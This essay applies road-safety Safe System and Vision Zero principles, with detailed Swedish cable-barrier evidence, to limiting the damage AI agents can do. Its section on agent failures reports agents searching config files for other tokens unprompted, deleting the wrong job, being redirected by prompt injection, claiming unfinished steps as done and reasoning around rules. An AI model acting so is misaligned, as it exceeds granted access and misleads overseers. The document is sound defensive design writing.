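# Designing AI deployments so that model errors are never catastrophic

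## The Safe System principle and why it might apply to AI agents

The Safe System approach to road safety accepts that people make mistakes and is designed to prevent those mistakes from causing death or serious injury. It comes from Vision Zero, a policy the Swedish parliament adopted in October 1997 with the long-term goal that nobody be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. Drivers will misjudge a gap, doze off or run a red light. Under this approach, the people who build roads, design cars and set speed limits take those mistakes as given and try to limit the harm to minor vehicle damage.

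The same reasoning may apply to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by operating software. Companies give agents access to code, databases and cloud accounts, and agents sometimes make mistakes with it. Much safety work tries to make models err less often. A designer following the Safe System approach would start by asking how much damage the next error could do.

### From the driver's fault to the designer's task

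Older road policy treated a crash as a driver's failure. The American car industry summed up its position as the "three E's" of engineering, education and enforcement. Education and enforcement were aimed at drivers, and engineering meant the engineering of roads. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that "safety" therefore covered only things outside the car makers' control. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked that framing. Nader drew attention to the "second collision", in which the occupant strikes the inside of the car, because a seat belt can soften that impact and driver training can't.

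Traffic law supported the older view. Tingvall and Haworth (1999) observe in *Vision Zero* that most countries impose a general duty to avoid accidents, so whenever one happens, at least one road user has by definition broken the rule. The authorities can then blame that person and leave the junction as it is. In *Vision Zero*, a 2023 chapter of recollections, Tingvall calls this blaming the victim. Matts-Åke Belin writes in a companion chapter that behavioural studies attributed about 90% of crashes to a human factor, which led policymakers to conclude that they needed to change human behaviour. Sweden's official goals of 1982 asked for a steady fall in the total number of people killed and injured. Belin notes that, on that measure, a fall in injuries could in theory offset a rise in deaths.

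The change began in January 1995, when the Swedish infrastructure minister, Ines Uusmann, asked Claes Tingvall, the new director of traffic safety at the national road administration, how many road deaths the country should have as its long-term target. Tingvall answered zero. His director general told him that evening that he did not expect a safety director who talked that way to last. But the minister liked the answer, and less than three years later every party in parliament voted for the policy, known as Vision Zero. Tingvall took the idea to Australia in 1998, where the head of the Victorian road authority hated it. Tingvall says a colleague there renamed it "Safe System" to make it easier to accept, and the two names have meant nearly the same thing since.

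### The rule about tolerance

Tingvall and Haworth summarize the core of the policy as "no foreseeable accident should be more severe than the tolerance of the human". By tolerance they mean the mechanical force a body can take without long-term loss of health. The policy builds on the work of William Haddon, an American safety expert who argued in the 1960s that kinetic energy is what injures people in a crash. Injury therefore depends on the dose of energy the body receives. A designer can prevent the crash or keep the dose below the threshold for injury. Since nobody expects to prevent every crash, most design work goes into limiting the dose. The dose depends on speed, so each road's speed limit is based on what the road and the vehicles can protect against.

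Tingvall and Haworth write that a safe intersection is one where no possible accident leads to serious health loss, and that it may have more accidents than a less safe one. Tingvall gives the example of the roundabout, which has little effect on the number of minor-injury crashes but prevents most deaths by changing the speed and angle of impact. Comparing designs only by their number of collisions could therefore lead someone to choose the less safe one.

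The rule also has conditions. The intersection may be safe only for people wearing seat belts in a reasonably crashworthy car, and Tingvall and Haworth doubt that anyone could build a road that is safe for people who don't wear them. Designers therefore have to state what they assume about the user and find ways to make the assumption true, for instance by designing a car that will not start until the belt is fastened.

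Economists objected early that if each further life costs more to save as deaths approach zero, an absolute rule will eventually take money from places where it would save more people. Tingvall replied that new methods had in practice made lives cheaper to save, and that because no employer may weigh workers' lives against profit, no road authority should either. The first reply is an empirical claim and could fail where cheap methods run out. The second is a moral premise about life and health, and it applies only partly to AI agents, many of whose errors lead to lost money or data. An absolute rule for those losses needs a high threshold. From here on, *harm threshold* means the level of loss that the people affected could not absorb or recover from, which no single error may exceed.

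Road authorities now usually present the approach as six principles. The wording below comes from U.S. DOT's *What Is a Safe System Approach?*, and some details come from the National Academies' *Applying the Safe System Approach to Transportation Planning, Design, and Operations* (2025).

- **Death and serious injuries are unacceptable.** Planners may not trade them against traffic capacity or travel time.
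- **Humans make mistakes.** These include slips in carrying out an intention, lapses of memory and errors of planning.
- **Humans are vulnerable.** The body's limits set the design, even for people who drive recklessly.
- **Responsibility is shared.** Governments, industry, researchers and the public all have a part, and under Vision Zero the ultimate responsibility lies with the designers of the system.
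- **Safety is proactive.** Engineers look for dangerous places before anyone dies there.
- **Redundancy is crucial.** If one part fails, the others still protect people. A wire-rope barrier, for example, catches a car whose lane-keeping technology has failed.

### What an AI agent is and how it goes wrong

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as tools for reading files, running commands and fetching web pages. When the model writes a request for a tool in the agreed format, ordinary software executes it and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and chooses its next step. This loop can run for hours without a person looking at it.

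Many tools need a credential, such as a password or an access token, which a service accepts as proof of permission. An agent that holds an engineer's token can generally do whatever the token allows, whether or not the task calls for it. An agent's tools and credentials together set the limit on what it can affect. The Collective Intelligence Project's essay *The AI Safety Paradox*, written by the research organisation's founding engineer, argues as its main practical point that an AI can act on the world only through the interfaces that people grant it.

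"Model error" here means any wrong action by the model, whether caused by a mistake, a misread instruction or manipulation by text it has read. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about Anthropic's coding agent, sorts dangerous actions by cause and gives examples from Anthropic's internal incident log.

An agent may be *overeager*, meaning that it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. One agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens. An agent may also make an *honest mistake* about what it is touching, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. When a user told an agent to "cancel my job", it picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's, and tried to delete it. In *prompt injection*, a third party redirects the agent by planting instructions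 in a web page or file that it reads. A *misaligned* model would pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic said at the time of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every release for it.

The company's defence in all four cases is to block the action. The reasoning behind a crash barrier is similar. A barrier works on a car that has left its lane whether the driver was drunk, asleep or avoiding a deer.

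Some of these failures closely resemble human ones. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint et al., 2025) takes the "dirty dozen", a standard list of twelve causes of human error, and finds a counterpart in agents for each. Fatigue corresponds to a task that needs more context than the model can process, so that it loses track of earlier safety instructions. Pressure corresponds to an agent that completes steps one and five of a five-step job and reports all five as done. The paper also describes two tendencies that make agents harder to plan for than people. A small change in wording can produce a large change in behaviour. And because an agent's output becomes part of its input, it may reject a forbidden action, rephrase it several times and eventually reason its way around the rule.

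### Why errors are certain at scale

Suppose that each action carries a probability *p* of serious error and that errors are independent of one another. The chance that a single action goes well is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* actions in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance of at least one serious error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At an illustrative rate of one serious error per 100,000 actions, the chance of at least one serious error in 300,000 actions is 1 − 0.99999^300,000, or about 95%, and the expected number is three. A company running a thousand agents, each taking 300 actions a day, would reach 300,000 actions in one day.

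A better model helps less than one might hope. If the error rate falls tenfold, to one in a million, the chance of at least one error over the same 300,000 actions falls to about 26%. If the company responds by giving its agents ten times as much work, the chance returns to 95%.

Real errors are correlated, because thousands of agents may run on the same model and share its weaknesses, and an attacker who finds a phrase that works will reuse it. For a given average rate, this clustering makes months with few or no failures more likely, but also months with many simultaneous failures. Published values for *p* are also hard to find. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among sessions the company's safety pipeline had already flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those under automated checking contained a severe harmful action that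 the user had not explicitly asked for. These figures do not measure the rate across ordinary use. For a designer, it is enough to know from the formula that any error rate above zero makes a serious error close to certain over enough actions.

How bad that error is depends on a different quantity, usually called the *blast radius*, which is the harm an agent can still cause despite all enforced limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing with capability and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give its model enough access to take down an internal service, but by the time of writing such access was routine.

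*Safety*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson about a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas early makes the tank safer even with thinner, less reliable walls. Improving a model is like thickening the walls. It is worth doing, but the deployment still needs the equivalent of a valve to keep the model's errors from becoming catastrophic.

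### Carrying the principle over

The idea of designing around machine error is older than today's agents. *How to make roads safer for AVs* (Axios, 2019) proposed the Safe System approach for automated vehicles, arguing that no amount of testing would prepare them for everything they would meet on the road. For AI in general, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) drew on decades of work on safety-critical software to argue that design choices in the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that the analysis must also cover the context of use and the institutions around it.

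The Collective Intelligence Project makes the argument in more everyday terms. Banks train their tellers but also set transaction limits and audit flags in case a teller is fooled, and airlines do not rely on flawless pilots. By contrast, the project argues, developers of AI products often skip ordinary security controls because they have seen a chatbot refuse to write malicious code. Bellay and colleagues distinguish a "person approach", which corrects the individual who erred, from a "system approach", which changes the surroundings so that inevitable errors do less harm. For an agent, retraining the model is the person approach. Both works give a reason to try the method, but neither tests how well it works.

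Kroll and colleagues come closest to the road analogy. They write that the goal in AI, as with cars, cannot be to eliminate failures or even crashes, and that the whole system must instead be able to survive bad events. They would also object to relying on technical limits alone, because they blame past disasters as much on organizational problems as on technical faults, citing rushed schedules, reluctance to hear bad news and managers who shipped products despite failed tests.

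The row-by-row correspondence below is an original construction, assembled from the road principles and from current practice with agents.

| On the road | With an AI agent | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Model | Expects errors and does not depend on perfect conduct |
| The body's tolerance of force | Harm threshold | Decides which losses no single error may cause |
| Speed | Blast radius | Keeps the possible harm below that threshold |
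| Median barrier | Enforced permission | Blocks the dangerous path whatever caused the error |
| Post-crash care | Recovery | Limits the lasting damage once an error has happened |

The barrier row has the firmest support in current practice. Willison (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's containment methods, quotes the company's reasoning that if credentials never enter the sandbox (the closed environment where the agent runs), they cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an inventive route.

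The analogy in the speed row is less secure. Speed is a single number, and engineers know roughly what each value does to a body. An agent's blast radius combines money, private data, lost work and sometimes physical harm, which have no common unit. Software permissions can also contain flaws that a capable model or an attacker might look for, whereas a road barrier stays the same whatever the driver wants, so the analogy is strongest for accidents and weakens as errors become more deliberate.

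Under the Swedish rule, a road can have a higher speed limit if a physical barrier separates the lanes, but not merely because drivers are said to have improved. The same logic should apply to AI agents, so a lower error rate would not by itself justify giving an agent wider access. The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the agent to work and grants it access, would first have to show that the limits around the agent can contain the larger errors that wider access makes possible.

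### "Never catastrophic" as a design standard

Tingvall and Haworth describe zero as a property of the finished system, not a target for a certain date, and planners use it to decide what to build next. "Never catastrophic" works in the same way for agents. A reviewer looks for any foreseeable single error whose damage would exceed the harm threshold. If there is one, the design fails, however rare the error may be, whereas a reviewer who multiplied probability by damage might have approved it. The deployer then has to narrow the access, add a barrier or make the damage recoverable before going ahead.

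Passing the review does not prove that a catastrophe cannot happen. Kroll and colleagues explain that a safety claim covers all the *foreseen* states of a system and its surroundings, under stated assumptions, and that events can refute the claim but never prove it absolutely. According to the Carnegie Mellon chapter, nobody can fully guarantee the safety of a nontrivial system, because an assumption about the environment may be wrong or a requirement missing. The word "foreseeable" limits the Swedish rule in the same way. When an agent causes a loss above the threshold, the deployer learns that the analysis missed a path or that a limit did not hold. Vision Zero's response to a road death then applies, which is to change the system so that a similar event cannot do the same harm again.

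## What happened on roads built this way

The best evidence about the Safe System approach comes from individual changes to roads, because researchers can compare a road before and after it was rebuilt, and can also compare it with roads that weren't rebuilt. National death totals are weaker evidence, since cars, traffic and policing change at the same time as the roads.

### Sweden's 2+1 roads

In the 1990s Sweden had about 3,700 km of main road that was 13 metres wide, with one lane in each direction and only paint between oncoming cars. Almost 100 people a year died on these roads and another 400 were severely injured, according to *Evaluation of 2+1-roads with cable barriers* (Carlsson, 2009), the final report on the programme to rebuild them. The deaths were about a quarter of all deaths on the national road network. *Results*, a set of slides by Vadeby, a researcher at the Swedish road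 research institute VTI, attributes more than 70% of the deaths to head-on crashes and cars running off the road.

Motorways would have cost far more than the road administration wanted to spend, so it kept the existing width and divided it into three lanes, two in one direction and one in the other. The extra lane switches sides every kilometre or two so that drivers in both directions can overtake, and a steel-cable barrier separates the two directions. The first barrier went up in the summer of 1998, on a stretch with a history of fatal crashes. The test met "considerable scepticism", according to *Median Barriers*, a page by Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration.

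A driver who drifts over the middle of a 2+1 road hits the cables instead of an oncoming car. The cables give way, so the car slows over a longer time and the people inside experience less force. This limits the energy that reaches them, as Haddon proposed. Stigson, Kullgren and Andersson (2022), in *Rural Road Design According to the Safe System Approach*, report that cable barriers can keep a car's deceleration below 5 g (five times the acceleration of gravity) even when it strikes at 45 degrees, while concrete barriers produce much higher decelerations. In frontal crashes, the risk of a moderate or worse injury is less than 25% when the average deceleration is below 9 g.

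Carlsson compared casualty rates on the rebuilt roads with normal rates for roads of the old type. According to Vadeby's summary, deaths fell by 77%. Deaths and serious injuries together fell by 63% where the speed limit was 90 km/h and by 51% where it was 110 km/h. The number of injury crashes did not change much. This comparison cannot rule out that the rebuilt roads differed from typical ones in other ways.

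Carlsson also had figures for roads with the same three-lane layout but just a painted median, which works only while the driver pays attention to it. Deaths and serious injuries on these roads were 31% below normal, about half the reduction on roads with a cable barrier and the same speed limit. *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median*, a case study by iRAP, a charity that rates road safety, reproduces the figures.

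### A stronger test on narrower roads

In 2009 Sweden began fitting barriers to roads only about 9 metres wide, with fewer overtaking lanes. In *Säker framkomlighet*, Vadeby and Björketun (2016) evaluated 15 such sections, totalling 105 km, for the Transport Administration. They compared each section before and after the rebuild, and corrected for changes in traffic and casualties across the state's rural roads.

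They also checked for *regression to the mean*. Authorities tend to rebuild a road after a run of bad years, and part of that run is usually bad luck. Casualties would then fall in the following years even if nobody touched the road, and a simple before-and-after study would credit the barrier with the improvement. To correct for this, Vadeby and Björketun replaced the observed number of casualties before the rebuild, *O*, with a weighted average of *O* and the number *E* that is normal for that type of road:

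adjusted number = *vE* + (1 − *v*)*O*, where *v* = 1 / (1 + *aE*)

The constant *a* is 0.1 for casualties. When *E* is small, *v* is close to 1 and the estimate relies mostly on the norm, because it is hard to judge how dangerous a road is from a few casualties. The correction changed almost nothing on these roads. Between junctions, there had been 0.0374 deaths and serious injuries per million kilometres driven, and the norm was 0.0376, so the authorities had not picked roads where chance had made casualties unusually high.

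The results below use crash data up to 2013. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the road | Deaths and serious injuries | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Between junctions | −63% (±27) | −28% (±23) |
| Whole road, leaving out one junction crash | −50% (±29) | −21% (±22) |
| Whole road, including that crash | −28% (±36) | −19% (±23) |

People usually quote the middle row. iRAP takes the same figures from a 2016 conference paper by Vadeby. Those figures leave out a 2012 crash in which six people were seriously injured and police suspected the driver of drinking. Only 19 people died or were seriously injured on the 15 sections after the rebuild, so one crash with six casualties changes the total a lot, and a statistician has good reason to show the result without it. But the Safe System approach assumes that some people will drive drunk, so an evaluation of it should count the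 harm they do. With the crash included, the data up to 2013 do not show a clear fall for the road as a whole.

With data for 2014, the fall becomes 62% without the crash and 44% with it, and both intervals exclude zero. But police reported injuries unusually badly that year, and Vadeby and Björketun advise caution with the later figures. The result between junctions is clear on either set of data. At junctions, where these roads have openings in the barrier, the study could not establish any improvement.

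### Why casualties fell more than crashes

If a barrier limits harm without preventing mistakes, deaths and serious injuries should fall much more than crashes. In the study of the narrow roads, deaths and serious injuries fell by about 50%, while injury crashes fell by 21%. Most of the gain came from milder crashes, with 38% fewer deaths and serious injuries per injury crash. The two reductions together account for the overall fall, since 0.79 × 0.62 is about 0.49.

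Even the 21% probably overstates how far mistakes declined, because injury crash counts leave out cars that hit the cables without hurting anyone. *Swedish Vision Zero Experience* (Bergh, Carlsson and Larsson, 2002) describes barrier crashes as very frequent but normally free of injury. Carlsson later put the rate on ordinary 2+1 roads at 0.59 strikes per million kilometres, a figure cited in Frith's 2020 review for New Zealand's transport agency, *A compendium providing a summary of the current knowledge on the implementation*. At that rate, a 2.4 km section near Vanneberga in southern Sweden, which carries about 14,700 vehicles a day, would have seven or eight strikes a year.

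The same pattern appeared in New Zealand. On a 9 km stretch of State Highway 1 near Rangiriri, engineers installed a 2+1 layout modelled on Sweden's. The only head-on crash recorded afterwards happened at an intersection, where the barrier had a gap. Crashes without injury increased. Each cable barrier repair cost about 2,700 New Zealand dollars on average, while the government valued a life lost on the road at 4.53 million. On the Centennial Highway, another road with a narrow cable barrier, Frith reports no serious crashes in the five years after installation. The authorities had also cut the speed limit there from 100 to 80 km/h, so the result cannot be attributed to the barrier alone.

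*An Empirical Bayes before-after evaluation of road safety effects of a new motorway* (Elvik et al., 2017) examines an undivided two-lane road in Østfold county, Norway, that was rebuilt as a divided four-lane road. The recorded number of people killed or seriously injured fell from 71 to 11, a 75% reduction after correcting for the long-term trend and regression to the mean. The number of injury accidents changed little. The rebuild involved more than a barrier, but the result is consistent with the Swedish studies.

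### Junctions and speed limits

A median barrier has to stop at a junction, where cars need to cross. Roundabouts can reduce the harm there by lowering the speed and angle of impact. Stigson and colleagues count 24 major points of potential conflict at an ordinary crossroads and four at a roundabout. The studies they review found up to 80% fewer injury crashes than at traditional junctions, and one of those studies looked at junctions where a roundabout had replaced traffic lights. That fall is larger than Tingvall's account of the roundabout would suggest, though 80% is the top of the range.

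Traffic lights, by contrast, depend on drivers obeying them. A driver who misses a red light enters the junction at full speed and may hit another car from the side. Modern cars with side airbags can protect their occupants in such a crash at up to about 60 km/h, and Swedish guidelines set a limit of 50 km/h where side impacts are possible. Stigson and colleagues therefore regard traffic lights as a way to keep traffic moving, not as a safety measure under Vision Zero.

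In the studies of roundabouts, pedestrian injuries fell, but cars and bicycles collided more often and more cyclists were hurt. A design that keeps crash forces within what a car's occupants can tolerate may do little for people outside the car. Anyone who evaluates such a design needs to count casualties separately for each group of users, because a fall in the total can hide a rise among the least protected people.

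In 2008 Sweden also began its first general review of rural speed limits since 1971, matching each limit to how well the road protected its users. Most reductions affected two-lane roads with a poor safety standard, while some 2+1 roads and good motorways got higher limits. Vadeby reports 17 fewer deaths a year overall, including 14 fewer on roads where the limit dropped from 90 to 80 km/h. Average speeds did not change significantly on comparison roads that kept their old limits.

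The roads where the limit rose make this evidence more convincing. On 2+1 roads where the limit fell from 110 to 100 km/h, 16 fewer people a year were seriously injured. On motorways where it rose from 110 to 120 km/h, 15 more people a year were seriously injured. Better cars or stricter policing would probably have reduced injuries on both, so the opposite changes suggest that speed itself made the difference. Several of the smaller groups had too few deaths to show a significant change.

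### Results for whole countries

*Road Safety Thematic Report* (Aarts, 2022), a review for the European Commission, concludes that early adopters of the Safe System approach cut road deaths by 30 to 50% over several years. The figures behind that range come from different kinds of calculation.

In the 1990s, the Netherlands began a programme that gave nearly every road a defined function, extended low speed limits in towns and on minor rural roads, and increased enforcement. Researchers estimated that 30% fewer people died in 2007 than would have died without the programme, and that its benefits were worth two to four times its costs. The result depends on their model of what would have happened otherwise. In Norway, road deaths fell faster after the country adopted Vision Zero, by 6.1% a year between 2001 and 2017 compared with 2.1% a year between 1970 and 2000. This is consistent with Vision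 Zero having reduced deaths, but other improvements after 2000 could have produced the same pattern.

Sweden's road deaths fell by more than half between the years before Vision Zero and the years after its main measures were in place. Trafikverket (2019) reports that about 400 people a year were dying on state roads when it studied the problem in 1996. In 2025 Sweden had 19 road deaths per million inhabitants, according to the European Transport Safety Council's annual *Ranking EU progress on road safety* (2026). In a population of about 10.6 million, that is roughly 200 deaths on all roads, state and municipal. Norway had the same rate, and the European Union average was 43.

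Sources disagree about how much of this came from the barriers. Aarts cites an estimate that 4,000 km of 2+1 road saves 100 lives a year, while Trafikverket estimates about 50 for some 2,900 km. The higher estimate is hard to reconcile with Carlsson's figures. Almost 100 people a year were dying on the wide roads before the programme, so to save 100 lives the barriers would have to prevent practically every death there, but Carlsson found that deaths fell by 77%. A figure between 50 and 80 lives a year seems more plausible.

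Cars also became safer during these years. Vadeby and Björketun's evaluation of the narrow 2+1 roads corrected for the background trend. Between the periods before and after the rebuild, yearly deaths and serious injuries on all the state's rural roads fell by 29%, and injury crashes fell by 12%. Without the correction, Vadeby and Björketun would have attributed a 73% fall in deaths and serious injuries to the barriers instead of 62%, based on data up to 2014 and excluding the junction crash.

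That 29% includes the effects of better cars, but also of lower speed limits, rumble strips and barriers on other roads, so it doesn't show how much was due to cars alone. Some of the credit for safer cars may also belong to the Safe System approach, which counts vehicles as part of the system and which Volvo and Mercedes-Benz adopted for their own designs. But judging national policy still requires separating out the effect of cars, because people in countries without Vision Zero bought safer cars too. The Swedish total supports the approach but doesn't show how many lives it saved.

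Recent progress has also been slow. The EU adopted the Safe System approach in its road safety framework for 2021 to 2030 and aims to halve deaths over the decade. By 2025 deaths had fallen 15% from their 2019 level, but a 31% fall was needed by then to be on track. No country that ETSC monitors, including Sweden, halved its road deaths between 2015 and 2025. Sweden's roads are among the safest in Europe, but more than 25 years after the vote in parliament, the country is still far from zero deaths.

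### Cities that adopted the goal

American cities have a much weaker record. Only two of 18 cities that adopted Vision Zero early had a statistically significant fall in road deaths by 2019.

Small numbers may explain part of this. If a city's road deaths fell from 30 in one year to 17 in a later year, the drop would be more than 40%, but it would not be statistically significant on a standard test, because chance alone could too easily produce a difference that large. The other 16 cities may therefore include some real improvements. But two successes out of 18 are also not much better than luck. Even if nothing had changed, tests at the usual 5% level would be expected to flag about one city in 20, half of them for a rise.

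Defenders reply that these cities adopted Sweden's goal but not its engineering. A city that runs a poster campaign but leaves its wide, fast streets unchanged has not tried Sweden's approach. Aarts partly supports this, reporting that some authorities use "vision zero" mainly as a political statement. They try to win public support and teach people to behave safely, but leave out the designer's duty to accommodate human error.

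The reply becomes circular, however, if people judge whether a city really adopted the approach by its death toll. A fair test would first record what each city built, such as how many junctions it rebuilt and how fast cars drive on its main streets. If deaths fell most in the cities that had changed most, the defence would hold up. The count of 18 cities does not show whether they did.

The roads also differ. Sweden's best results come from rural highways, where a barrier can separate cars from other cars. In a city, many of the people at risk are on foot or on a bicycle, and they have to cross the streets that drivers use. Swedish guidelines call for 30 km/h wherever cars and pedestrians may collide, but Stigson and colleagues write that a speed limit alone does not slow drivers enough in such places, which also need physical measures such as humps or a kinked lane. Those measures inconvenience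 every driver on the street, so a city council may find them harder to approve than a barrier on a country road.

Even if the defence is right, the approach has a practical weakness, since an authority can announce it, receive credit and build very little. A company could do the same with AI agents by promising that no error will be catastrophic while leaving the agents' access as wide as before. The evidence from roads does not support such a promise.

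### Whether protected drivers take more risks

An old objection to safety engineering is that people who feel protected take more risks, which offsets part of the protection. The best-known version comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and that this harmed pedestrians.

Vadeby reports that average speeds on Swedish 2+1 roads with a 90 km/h limit rose by about 2 km/h. At 90 km/h, that increase adds between 4 and 5% to a car's kinetic energy. Drivers may have felt safer behind a barrier, but the new lane for passing slow lorries would have raised the average anyway.

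The casualty figures already include any harm caused by drivers taking more risks, such as driving faster, because of the barrier. Casualties still fell by half or more on the roads between junctions, so this compensation may have reduced the barrier's benefit there but did not cancel it.

The frequent barrier strikes do not show recklessness either. Before the rebuild, a driver could drift half a metre over the centre line and return without anyone noticing, whereas the same lapse now leaves a dent. According to Frith, video recordings on New Zealand's Centennial Highway showed northbound drivers keeping further from the new barrier than they had from the painted line.

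Vadeby and Björketun excluded crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and mopeds, so their results cannot test Peltzman's concern about people outside the car. Carlsson did include these groups. In a passage quoted by iRAP, he reports that deaths and serious injuries among vulnerable road users, relative to traffic, fell by about 90% on the wider 2+1 roads that still admit them. Some cyclists may have stopped using these roads, which would reduce casualties without making cycling safer. Motorcyclists could not avoid the roads as easily. Trafikverket reports that their risk fell by 40 to 50%, although critics had feared that the barriers would injure them.

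The clearest case of compensation came from the road authority itself, which chose to give up some of the added safety for shorter journeys. On 14 of the 15 narrow sections, it raised the speed limit from 90 to 100 km/h when it installed the barrier. Casualties still fell, so the barrier more than offset the effect of the extra speed. But speed still mattered on roads with barriers. In Carlsson's figures, ordinary 2+1 roads with a 110 km/h limit had about 70% more deaths and serious injuries per kilometre driven than those with a limit of 90. That gap is large, though the two sets of roads may have differed in other ways.

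Deployers of AI agents may be similarly tempted to widen access after adding a safeguard, so any evaluation of the safeguard should measure the deployment as it runs afterwards.

### Which parts have good evidence

The evidence is strongest for median barriers. Studies in Sweden, Norway and New Zealand, using different methods and covering different kinds of road, all found large reductions in severe harm, and the injuries changed as the theory predicts. The evidence for lower speed limits is also good, because casualties fell when limits were lowered and rose when they were raised. Many studies support roundabouts for protecting car occupants and pedestrians, but roundabouts are known to increase the risk to cyclists.

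Measures that only warn or deter drivers have smaller or less certain effects. Grooves milled along the centre line make a car rumble when it drifts. Vadeby and Björketun found that they cut deaths and serious injuries by 15%, but the result was significant only after correction for regression to the mean. Similar grooves on motorway shoulders cut them by 12% after the same correction. Speed cameras appear to do better. They slowed the fastest drivers most, and Vadeby reports 30% fewer deaths. Vadeby's slides do not describe a comparison group, so part of that fall may reflect the general trend.

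There is much less evidence for the policy ideas in this approach. Nobody has isolated the effect of giving designers ultimate responsibility, or of setting the goal at zero rather than a low number. Redundancy is also hard to test because it mainly helps in the rare cases where another protection has failed. Sweden adopted these ideas along with thousands of kilometres of barrier, and the ideas may well be why it built the barriers at all. The experience of the American cities suggests that setting the goal does not by itself lead a city to make the engineering changes.

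## Finding the worst an agent can do and setting a limit

To set a speed limit, road designers start from the kinetic energy of a moving car, which is half its mass times the square of its speed:

*E* = ½*mv*²

A 1,500 kg car carries about 145 kJ of kinetic energy at 50 km/h and about 52 kJ at 30 km/h, so cutting the speed by 40% removes 64% of the energy. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to its weight and to the square of its speed.

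No such formula exists for an agent. A deployer has to list what the agent can reach and estimate how much damage it could do before anyone stopped it.

### How roads set the limit

Tingvall and Haworth turned their rule about human tolerance into a table of long-term maximum speeds. The table assumes well-designed cars in which everyone wears a seat belt.

| What can happen on the road | Highest speed (km/h) |
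|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 |
| A car hits the side of another car at an intersection | 50 |
| Two cars collide head-on | 70 |
| A car can hit only the road's own structures | 100+ |

Better protection allows a higher limit, so a town that wants cars to pass a pedestrian crossing at more than 30 km/h has to separate the people from the traffic. If it won't pay for that, it has to keep cars at 30. According to the European Commission's *Designing to keep injury severity low*, Sweden adopted these speeds as a basis for its limits, and the Netherlands followed them in its own safety programme.

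The evidence behind the numbers was thin. Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, including Tingvall, acknowledge in *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle* that nobody had the data to validate the numbers at the time. In *Proposed vehicle impact speed*, Jurewicz, Sobhani and colleagues (2015) matched 30, 50 and 70 km/h to a 10% risk of death on Swedish curves published without a source. They add that only 1 to 7% of injury crashes in 80 km/h zones in Victoria, Australia, were fatal, so a design that accepts a 10% risk of death may not improve on existing roads.

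Newer studies mostly estimate the impact speed at which the risk of a *serious* injury reaches 10%. For pedestrians, Jurewicz and colleagues put it at 20 km/h. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found about 24 km/h in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024). Both figures are below the 30 km/h in the table.

For head-on crashes between cars, the estimates run from 30 km/h in Jurewicz and colleagues to 75 km/h in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads* (Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues, 2024). Part of the gap probably comes from the cars, because Lubbe and colleagues counted only people wearing seat belts in modern or well-rated models. The estimates also depend on the crash data. Lubbe and colleagues used records from German investigators, who attend a crash only if someone reports an injury, so they estimated how many harmless crashes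 were missing and added them. Without that correction, the speed for a 10% risk to someone sitting on the struck side of a car came out at 140 km/h instead of 70.

The 10% threshold is also a choice. *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review by the Road Safety Foundation, a British charity, explains that no vehicle speed is free of risk and that researchers use 10% because they have too few cases to estimate lower risks reliably. A stricter threshold lowers the limit considerably. In an American study that Rizzi and colleagues cite, the risk of serious injury in a head-on crash was 10% at 53 km/h and 1% at 28 km/h. Counting moderate injuries too lowers the speed at which the risk reaches 10% from 75 to 25 km/h in the study by Lubbe and colleagues.

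Rizzi and colleagues set the acceptable impact speed for pedestrians at zero, because even a slow car can knock someone to the ground. They would limit cars to 5–7 km/h where people walk freely, and allow 40 km/h on streets with clear views, where future cars should be able to brake in time. They would allow 100 km/h or more only on roads with continuous barriers in the middle and at the sides.

These studies give different speeds but use the same method as the 1999 table. Designers work out what can collide, decide which injuries are unacceptable, and then lower the speed or add protection. A deployer can take the same steps with an agent.

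### Listing what the agent can reach

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses blast radius in its usual sense and adds two useful terms. An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the places it can send things. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential result it can produce before another independent decision is required.

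The reviewer should start by listing everything the agent can reach, based on its tools and credentials rather than its job description, since a token may allow more than the job requires. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its backups. Jarmak also points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities.

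According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, risk grows when an agent moves from tools that only read to tools that act, and from a closed environment to an open one. It also grows with the stakes and range of the tasks, and when AI systems write the tools.

Reviewers also have to consider combinations of capabilities. An agent that can read customer records but can't send anything out has no direct way to publish them, but adding an email tool gives it one. OpenAI therefore recommends testing capabilities together as well as separately. One way is to pair every source of sensitive data with every outside destination and check whether the agent could move data from one to the other.

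### Finding the maximum completed effect

For each path on the list, the reviewer asks what the agent could finish before a person or another system has to approve its request. The approval has to be independent, because an agent that can approve its own requests isn't limited by the approval step.

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve every message, the agent cannot send one on its own. But the agent has already read the customer's file by the time a person reviews the reply, and approving messages doesn't stop the data from leaving by another permitted route.

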